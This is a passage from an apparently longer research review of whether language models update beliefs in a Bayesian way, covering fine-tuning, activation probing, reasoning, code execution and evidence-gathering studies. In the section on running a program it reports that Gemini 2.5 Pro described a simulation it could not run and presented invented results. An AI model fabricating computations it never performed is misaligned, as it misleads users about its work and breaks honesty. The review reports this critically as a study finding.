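A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming any belief about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such beliefs in the models that Qiu and colleagues trained. They asked whether a model acts like the Assistant, represents the Assistant's beliefs, uses them, and turns them into choices in the same way. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B.

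In the fifth round, Bayesian-taught Gemma made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for oracle-taught Gemma. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, while oracle-taught Gemma gave them 48% and 26%.

The researchers trained linear readouts to recover the Assistant's probabilities for each preference from a model's activations. Before the fifth round, the KL divergence between the recovered and correct probabilities was 0.25 for the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 for the oracle-taught one. Treating every preference level as equally likely would give about 0.66, and the readout from untrained Gemma was hardly better.

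The researchers next replaced part of the activations with a pattern representing a strong preference, such as one for short flights. The score averages how often the model switched to the correct new flight when it should have and how often it kept its answer when it should have. A model that never switches scores 0.5. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the oracle-taught one 0.52, which suggests that only the first relied on its beliefs about the user. However, the researchers chose which layers and tokens to change by testing the Bayesian-taught model, and the oracle-taught model may represent its beliefs elsewhere.

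In a further comparison, the researchers calculated the best flight exactly from the beliefs they had recovered from each model. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement with the Assistant by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, compared with a 9-point rise, to 78%, for the oracle-taught model. The Bayesian-taught model thus made nearly full use of the beliefs the researchers could recover, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves.

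The limit in the title refers to a model's beliefs about the user's preferences, not to its likelihoods, which are how probable it considers a choice under given preferences. The study did not measure likelihoods and used the change in belief from one round to the next as a stand-in. It therefore cannot show whether the inaccurate beliefs result from wrong likelihoods or from faulty updating with correct ones.

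The claim also depends on the readout and the model. A linear readout recovers only some of the information in a network, so a better readout might recover more accurate beliefs that the model does not use. Llama showed the same pattern as Gemma, with gains of 3 and 10 points, but Qwen did not. Calculating the choice exactly raised agreement by 7 points for Bayesian-taught Qwen and 6 for oracle-taught Qwen, and changing Qwen's activations had almost no effect.

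### Better beliefs without better decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained beliefs and decisions separately. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy. One version of Qwen3-8B earned a reward for stating a probability close to the correct posterior:

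reward = 1 − (stated probability − correct posterior)²

Training rewarded another version for choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. The tasks were to predict outcomes from a table of 300 earlier cases, forecast hail, and assess patients from clinical notes.

A model can make the right decision even if the probability it states is wrong. Suppose a needless hail warning carries a loss of 3 and a missed storm a loss of 7. If the correct probability of hail is 40%, warning has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and staying silent has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so the forecaster should warn. A model that states a probability of 20% should stay silent by its own estimate, which would raise the expected loss by 1.0. If it warns anyway, its wrong estimate doesn't increase the expected loss.

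Training on beliefs made the stated probabilities more accurate, but decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Training on decisions improved the decisions and left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Rewarding beliefs on some examples and decisions on others improved both. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

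The flight task showed a similar gap between the preferences a model stated and the flights it recommended. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the user's preferences, flights calculated from its statements were right 79% of the time, but its own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Qwen trained on Bayesian examples recommended the right flight 68% of the time, but the preferences it stated led to the right flight only 36% of the time, hardly better than before training. Better recommendations are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to update its beliefs in general.

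### Installing an ability or bringing it out

These gains could mean that training on Bayesian examples gave the models a new ability, or that it elicited one they already had, much as a reminder of the rules can help a player who knows the game. The difference matters for the claim that Bayesian updating emerges from ordinary training, because an ability that was only elicited would still have come from that training.

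The small amount of training suggests that it drew out an ability the models already had rather than building a new one. The models saw each of the 6,240 conversations once, in batches of 128, so training updated their weights only about 49 times. This took about an hour per model on four processors. By contrast, one of the small transformers described earlier, which were trained from scratch, made no progress in its first 80,000 steps. The tasks differ, but 49 steps is very few for learning a new method of inference. Gemma also reached 70% with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones.

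The prompting experiments suggest that training gives the model a new ability rather than drawing out one it already had. Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma to reason step by step, gave it the flights as plain numbers, showed it only correct examples, and added its own estimates of the user's preferences to the prompt. Its recommendations were right 36% to 39% of the time in every case. If prompting could easily draw out an existing ability, one of these changes should have helped more. The researchers acknowledge that other prompts might work better.

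Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Tsvilodub and colleagues say that training "installs" beliefs, because their readouts found almost none in untrained Gemma. But they also link their results to the theory that fine-tuning mainly changes how models express information they already encode. Untrained Gemma did have some information about the user. Its stated preferences led to the right flight 48% of the time, compared with 72% after Bayesian teaching. Because all preferences were equally common, the untrained model could have beaten 33% only by learning from the user's choices.

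Transfer to hotels and shopping does not show whether training installed a new general skill or elicited an existing one, because both would carry over. The drop in accuracy on hotels suggests that the models also learned something specific to flights.

Neither reading fits all the evidence. The untrained models could evidently learn a little from users' choices, and training improved both this inference and their ability to turn beliefs into recommendations. Because training added so much so quickly, it probably built on existing abilities, but no experiment has shown that untrained Gemma could have reached 76% with the right prompt.

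These conclusions apply to small models from 2024, because Qiu and colleagues did not teach larger models or models trained to reason. Llama 3 70B reached 58% without being taught. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly errors on the simplest tables when they reasoned before answering, without additional training on Bayesian examples. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* also reports that extended reasoning greatly improves inference. Teaching might therefore add much less to models that reason before answering.

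### Noisy users and changing preferences

In the training conversations, every user chose consistently according to fixed preferences, and the prompt stated that these preferences "remain the same". A model could therefore learn to imitate the Assistant perfectly without learning when to trust evidence less.

Qiu and colleagues tested their trained models with users who sometimes picked a flight other than their favourite. When users did this 10% to 60% of the time, Bayesian-taught Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma also did better than the Assistant when tested with real people, whose choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time.

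The Assistant is easy to beat here because its likelihood gives zero probability to mistaken choices. Suppose a user picks the wrong flight 40% of the time, with those mistakes split equally between the other two flights. A choice then has a probability of 0.6 under preferences that favour the chosen flight and 0.2 under other preferences, so it should triple the odds in favour of the first group. The Assistant instead rules out the second group completely, so a single mistake can eliminate the user's true preferences. A Bayesian observer that allowed for mistakes would be a better standard, but the researchers did not include one.

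Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one or three of a user's choices with random ones. Bayesian-taught Gemma agreed with the Assistant about as often with one random choice as with none, but less often with three. In both cases, the beliefs recovered from its activations were much more certain than the Assistant's. The model may not have become cautious enough, but the researchers suspect that the readouts caused the difference, because they had trained them only on data without noise. Neither study gave the models information about how reliable a user was, so neither shows whether training teaches them to give unreliable choices less weight.

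No one appears to have tested these models on a user whose preferences change. Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not affect how often Bayesian-taught Gemma agreed with the Assistant. Ignoring order is correct when the user's preferences are fixed, but it would make the model slow to adapt if they changed halfway through. A Bayesian teacher that allowed for change could provide examples of faster adaptation, but the Assistant's prior rules out changes in preferences.

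The closest evidence comes from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), which tested whether models revise an answer after someone withdraws part of the evidence for it. Fine-tuning on such cases helped more than explicit instructions did. On problems where the answer should change, it raised accuracy by 33.7 percentage points in one set of reasoning problems and 44.7 in another, although some results got worse. Some of the improvement carried over to datasets outside the training data. However, the models were told that the evidence had changed, whereas a model tracking a user's preferences would have to notice a change from the user's choices alone.

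## What written-out reasoning and code execution add

Bayesian teaching improves updating by changing a model's weights. Researchers can also let a model write out its reasoning or run code before it answers, so that it can calculate the posterior explicitly without any change to its weights. Filbry and colleagues found that open models that updated badly when they answered immediately came close to the correct posterior when they could reason first. On a harder problem, reasoning was not enough, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only when it could run code.

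### 20 Questions and ProteinWorld

In 20 Questions, the model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal. The researchers ran 40 games, each with a different animal. The model keeps a list of candidates and scores how well each one fits all the answers so far. These scores, rescaled to add up to one, are its posterior.

Nobody knows the correct probabilities in this game, so the researchers tested coherence by comparing the model's posterior with one calculated from its own likelihoods. The model answers as each candidate animal and gives the probability of each answer. Suppose a sea otter would give the three observed answers with a probability of 0.9 each, and a platypus with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The products are 0.73 and 0.36, so the sea otter should get 67% if both animals were equally probable beforehand. If the model then rates the overall fit at 0.9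 for the sea otter and 0.3 for the platypus, its posterior for the sea otter is 75%, which is inconsistent with the 67% its likelihoods imply.

ProteinWorld tests posterior accuracy with a classification problem that uses invented names, so a model cannot rely on facts it has read. Each world has eight classes of protein, eight numerical attributes whose distributions differ between classes, and six experiments. The model receives a prompt with the prior, all the distributions and the results so far, and must give the probability of each class. The researchers generated five worlds and made each class the hidden one once per world, which gave 40 runs.

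Researchers measured the KL divergence between the model's posterior and the reference posterior for the same evidence. To measure the practical effect of bad updates, they also ran a Bayesian agent that gathered its own evidence, and compared the probabilities that the agent and the model gave to the true answer.

### Immediate answers

Without reasoning, all five open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 35B and two Gemma 4 models) diverged far from the Bayesian agent after a few experiments in both tests. By the end, each gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the agent did. This gap is a difference between two probabilities, though Filbry and colleagues call it a 30% reduction in success rates. In 20 Questions, the weaker models ended up giving the true answer a probability close to 0%.

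An example with four classes shows a typical error. An experiment returned −1.47 for an attribute that averages −0.78 in Xylocorein and 0.94 in Nebulase. Given the spread of each class, this result is 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase.

| Class | Prior | Correct posterior | Gemma-4-31B, immediate | Gemma-4-31B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 25% | 96.7% | 64.3% | 96.7% |
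| Nebulase | 25% | 3.3% | 35.7% | 3.3% |
| Thalassogen | 25% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cryovitin | 25% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In its immediate answer, Gemma picked the right class and ruled out the two impossible ones, but it rated Xylocorein only 1.8 times as probable as Nebulase. The answer's KL divergence from the correct posterior was about 0.46 bits.

### Reasoning before answering

The researchers tested the three newer models again with reasoning switched on. On the simple version of ProteinWorld, the KL divergence fell close to zero no matter how many experiments the model had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In 20 Questions, all three models improved substantially, and Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

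In the four-class example, Gemma wrote the formula for a Gaussian density, evaluated it for each class, multiplied by the prior and rescaled the results. When models failed on such problems, they had usually made an arithmetic error or run out of tokens. Models also rechecked correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would take a lot of compute over a long series of updates.

In 20 Questions, the conditions with and without reasoning also differed in how the researchers obtained the probabilities. Without reasoning, they read the probabilities from the tokens "Yes" and "No", and with reasoning, the model stated them as numbers. Some of the improvement may come from this difference. In ProteinWorld, the models stated their probabilities in both conditions, so that comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning.

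A model may also keep reasoning with its reasoning mode switched off. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that such a model can still write a step-by-step solution in its answer, and *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests whether six models follow instructions not to think. Filbry and colleagues allowed only the tokens needed to state the probabilities, which largely rules out hidden working in their baseline. Ma and colleagues also asked for only a number, but GPT-5 Mini still did some reasoning.

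### Running a program

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and every experiment gives a noisy result that depends on at least two attributes. The likelihood of a result is an average over all possible combinations of attribute values, and no formula gives it. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random proteins from each class, calculates how probable the observed result is for each protein, and averages those probabilities within each class.

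Gemini 2.5 Pro set up this problem correctly, identified that the problem had no exact formula, and chose Monte Carlo simulation, but it had no way to run a simulation. According to Google's summary of its reasoning, it described drawing the samples anyway and reported made-up results. The table shows its answers in an example with four classes and two experiments.

| Class | Correct posterior | Reasoning | Reasoning, simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
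|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

When the prompt forbade simulation, Gemini stopped inventing results but made a different mistake. It concluded from the average attribute values that Luminase and Somatoplexin were practically impossible, without accounting for how much individual proteins vary, when their combined probability should have been 42%.

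KL divergence penalizes such false certainty heavily. Even after the researchers replaced zeros with one in a million, this answer is about 7 bits from the correct posterior, compared with 1.5 bits for the invented simulation. Yet the simulation put 59% of the probability in the wrong place, while this answer misplaced only 42%. The heavier penalty makes sense when more evidence is coming, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

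With access to Python, Gemini wrote a program that drew a million samples per class, and its answers came within 1.4 percentage points of the correct ones. Across all runs, its KL divergence fell close to zero and it matched the Bayesian agent.

Only one model took this test with code, so the result shows what a model can do but not how models typically perform. Not every model invents a simulation. In the same situation, Gemma-4-31B noticed that it could not run code and went straight to a rough calculation. Gemini described the right method but invented the results and ended with a posterior that the method had not produced, which is a reason to check a model's numbers as well as its argument.

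When a model runs code, the computer does the arithmetic, but the model still has to recognise the problem and translate it into a program. ProteinWorld makes the translation fairly easy because the prompt states every distribution. In most real problems, the model would have to supply the likelihoods itself. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this division of labour, in which a language model contributes knowledge of the world and a program computes the posterior. If the model's knowledge is wrong, the posterior will be coherent but inaccurate.

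### Gathering evidence and integrating it

In ProteinWorld, a program chose each experiment by calculating which one should be most informative given the model's current beliefs. The test therefore does not show whether a model would look for the right evidence on its own. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured how models gather evidence separately from how they integrate it.

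The game has four buttons that show red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then says which button is biased. The prompt states the percentages but does not mention Bayes' rule. The researchers tested a wide range of models and 46 people. Each model played at least 1,400 games at every reasoning setting, and each person played 100 games.

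They compared each player with two others. The first sees the same colours as the player but chooses the button with the highest posterior probability. The second chooses the same way but also decides which buttons to press, using a near-optimal strategy that the researchers found by reinforcement learning. If a model is right in 45% of games, the first in 60% and the second in 70%, the model loses 15 percentage points through poor inference and 10 through poor sampling.

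More reasoning greatly reduced the inference loss, by about as much as it raised overall success. The best reasoning models matched or exceeded people at inference. Reasoning reduced the sampling loss only modestly, and the top quarter of people still chose buttons much better than any model. Overall, people were right in about 61% of games, similar to the best model, GPT-5 Mini. The top quarter of people did about 7 percentage points better. Only reasoning models did better in longer games, so the others made little use of the additional evidence.

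The researchers also fitted a model of how players remember evidence and act on it. In log form:

memory = discount factor × old memory + new evidence

probability of choosing a button ∝ (belief in that button)^κ

The biased button never changes during a game, so the correct discount factor is 1. A factor above 1 gives early evidence more weight than late evidence. With κ = 1, a player chooses each button in proportion to its belief that the button is the biased one. With a large κ, it nearly always chooses the most probable one. The formula also includes a preference for particular buttons, which the examples below omit.

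| Player | Discount factor | κ for the final answer | κ for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, less reasoning | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 1.04 | 2.34 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, less reasoning | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, more reasoning | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b, less reasoning | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning | 0.98 | 1.82 | 0.00 |
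| People (two groups) | 1.03 and 1.06 | 1.18 and 1.70 | 0.38 and 0.62 |
| Near-optimal player | 1.02 | 9.97 | 0.61 |

Suppose the correct probabilities of the four buttons are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. GPT-5's κ implies that it picks the most probable button 44% of the time with little reasoning and 90% of the time with more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with little reasoning, gave evidence from nine rounds earlier about a quarter of the weight of the latest evidence, although the prompt described a fixed bias. Reasoning removed this discounting of older evidence.

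GPT-5's discount factor was close to 1 even with little reasoning, so its gain from more reasoning came mainly from a higher κ. A low κ could mean that a model gave every piece of evidence too little weight, or that it had the correct belief but answered partly at random. The game records only the final choice, so the fit cannot show which of these problems the reasoning reduced.

The wording of the final question may have added to the inference loss. The instructions were to identify the biased button, but the final question was which one "had the highest ratio of RED". If button A showed red on its only press and button B showed red on eight of nine, A would have the higher ratio, but B would be about 12 times as likely to be the biased one. A model that took the question literally would choose A and lose points.

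Other work also suggests that reasoning does little to improve the search for evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) asked models to discover hidden rules. Reasoning made three Qwen3 models much more successful but did not reduce their tendency to choose tests that would confirm their existing hypotheses.

In a more favourable result from Filbry and colleagues, three reasoning models did about as well at 20 Questions when they chose their own questions as when BED-LLM, an earlier system, maintained the beliefs and selected the questions for them. However, the models were carrying out a good search strategy that the researchers had supplied in the prompt, which instructed them to list possible animals and calculate the expected information gain of each question.

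### Problems without stated probabilities

The clearest gains come from tasks that give the model the relevant numbers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning can make updating worse on open-ended questions. The researchers asked models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 to forecast events, judge disputed opinions and predict whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model rated the belief expressed at the start and end of each response.

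The Martingale Score is the slope of a model's change in belief against its starting belief. It should be zero under the martingale property. With a slope of 0.1 and an average belief that stays at 50%, a model that starts at 80% would end at 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% would end at 17%. He et al. found positive slopes in most models and in all three kinds of question, and chain-of-thought reasoning was among the methods more likely to produce them.

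A positive slope could appear even if the reasoning is sound, because a model might open with a cautious statement and then express the stronger view it started with. But higher scores also went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests the pattern is not just a matter of style.

Reasoning may also fail to correct a model's misjudgment of how reliable a source is. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models responded to whether a source described its methods in a convincing style and largely ignored whether its numbers made sense. This matters for precision weighting because a model that misjudges a source's reliability will give it the wrong weight even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

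In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, reasoning left Gemma 4 31B's results essentially unchanged on four tasks the model could already do. The human-like inference in the button game does not extend to every kind of uncertainty. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked eight reasoning models how likely 210 everyday conclusions were, and none reproduced the spread of human answers. These questions have no known posterior, so the difference from people is not evidence that the models' answers were less Bayesian.

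### How failed updates and correct shifts can both occur

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning generally violate Bayes' rule, while Ma and colleagues conclude that capable models often adapt as the rule requires, mostly without reasoning. Both findings can hold because the tests differ in what they measure. In ProteinWorld, a model must give a full distribution over eight hypotheses and is penalised for every error in it, whereas the Bayesian Consistency Score checks only whether one number, the prior weight, moves in the right direction.

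In the four-class example, a test of direction would count three of the four shifts in Gemma's immediate answer as Bayes-consistent, even though the posterior as a whole was badly wrong. Gemma correctly raised the probability of Xylocorein and lowered those of Thalassogen and Cryovitin, but it raised Nebulase from 25% to 36% when it should have lowered it to 3%. Samanta and colleagues found a similar pattern on coin flips, where models usually moved in the right direction by the wrong amount.

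The tests also involve different abilities, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. In ProteinWorld, the prompt gives the reliability of the evidence, and the hard part is the calculation. Evaluating eight Gaussian densities takes many steps, which a model can work through in written-out reasoning. In the marker task, the final average would be easy to calculate, but the prompt doesn't specify how much weight a blurred image should get, so the model has to adjust implicitly to the quality of its own perception.

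Llama 4 Maverick may be an example. It had the second-highest consistency score in the psychophysics BayesBench, without a reasoning mode. In the button game, Guiomar and colleagues fitted it with a κ of only 0.21 and a discount factor of zero. The low κ indicates that its choices hardly depended on the colours. The discount factor would mean that only the latest colour affected them, but this estimate is uncertain because the colours had so little effect overall.

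Nobody appears to have repeated the blur tests on one model with reasoning fully on and then fully off. If reasoning mainly helps with calculation, it should improve the answers when the prompt states a measurement's standard deviation, and help much less when the model must estimate the noise from the image. Reasoning could even make the answers worse, if it led the model to rely on an estimate it would otherwise have discounted.

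### Whether learned reasoning counts as emergence

The ProteinWorld prompt does not name Bayes' rule or any other method, so the models chose the right formula without explicit instruction. But the prompt supplies a prior and likelihoods and asks how probable each class is, which amounts to asking for a posterior. This is a standard statistics exercise, and language models are trained on many statistics textbooks.

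*HyperThink* notes that models typically learn to produce long reasoning traces through reinforcement learning after pretraining. This training rewards results on other problems, some of which may be probability exercises. If none are, success on ProteinWorld is a by-product of general training, one of the two senses of "emerges" that Nakkiran and colleagues distinguish. Even then, success would not show that next-word prediction alone is enough, which is the claim the log-loss argument supports. Base models that reason only because they are prompted to would be a better test of that claim.

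Explicit calculation is also only weakly comparable to what people do in the human experiments. People who lean towards the average when they judge a length do so without knowing it, and many could not calculate a posterior on paper. A reasoning model that solves ProteinWorld is more like a student in a statistics exam, and we can infer little from a correct exam answer about how the student judges distances.

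The button game is a somewhat better test of spontaneous updating, because the model has to make a choice and never has to give a probability. But the prompt still includes how often each kind of button shows red. A stronger test would leave out the prior, the likelihoods and any mention of probability, and the model could succeed only by inferring that some of its evidence was less reliable.
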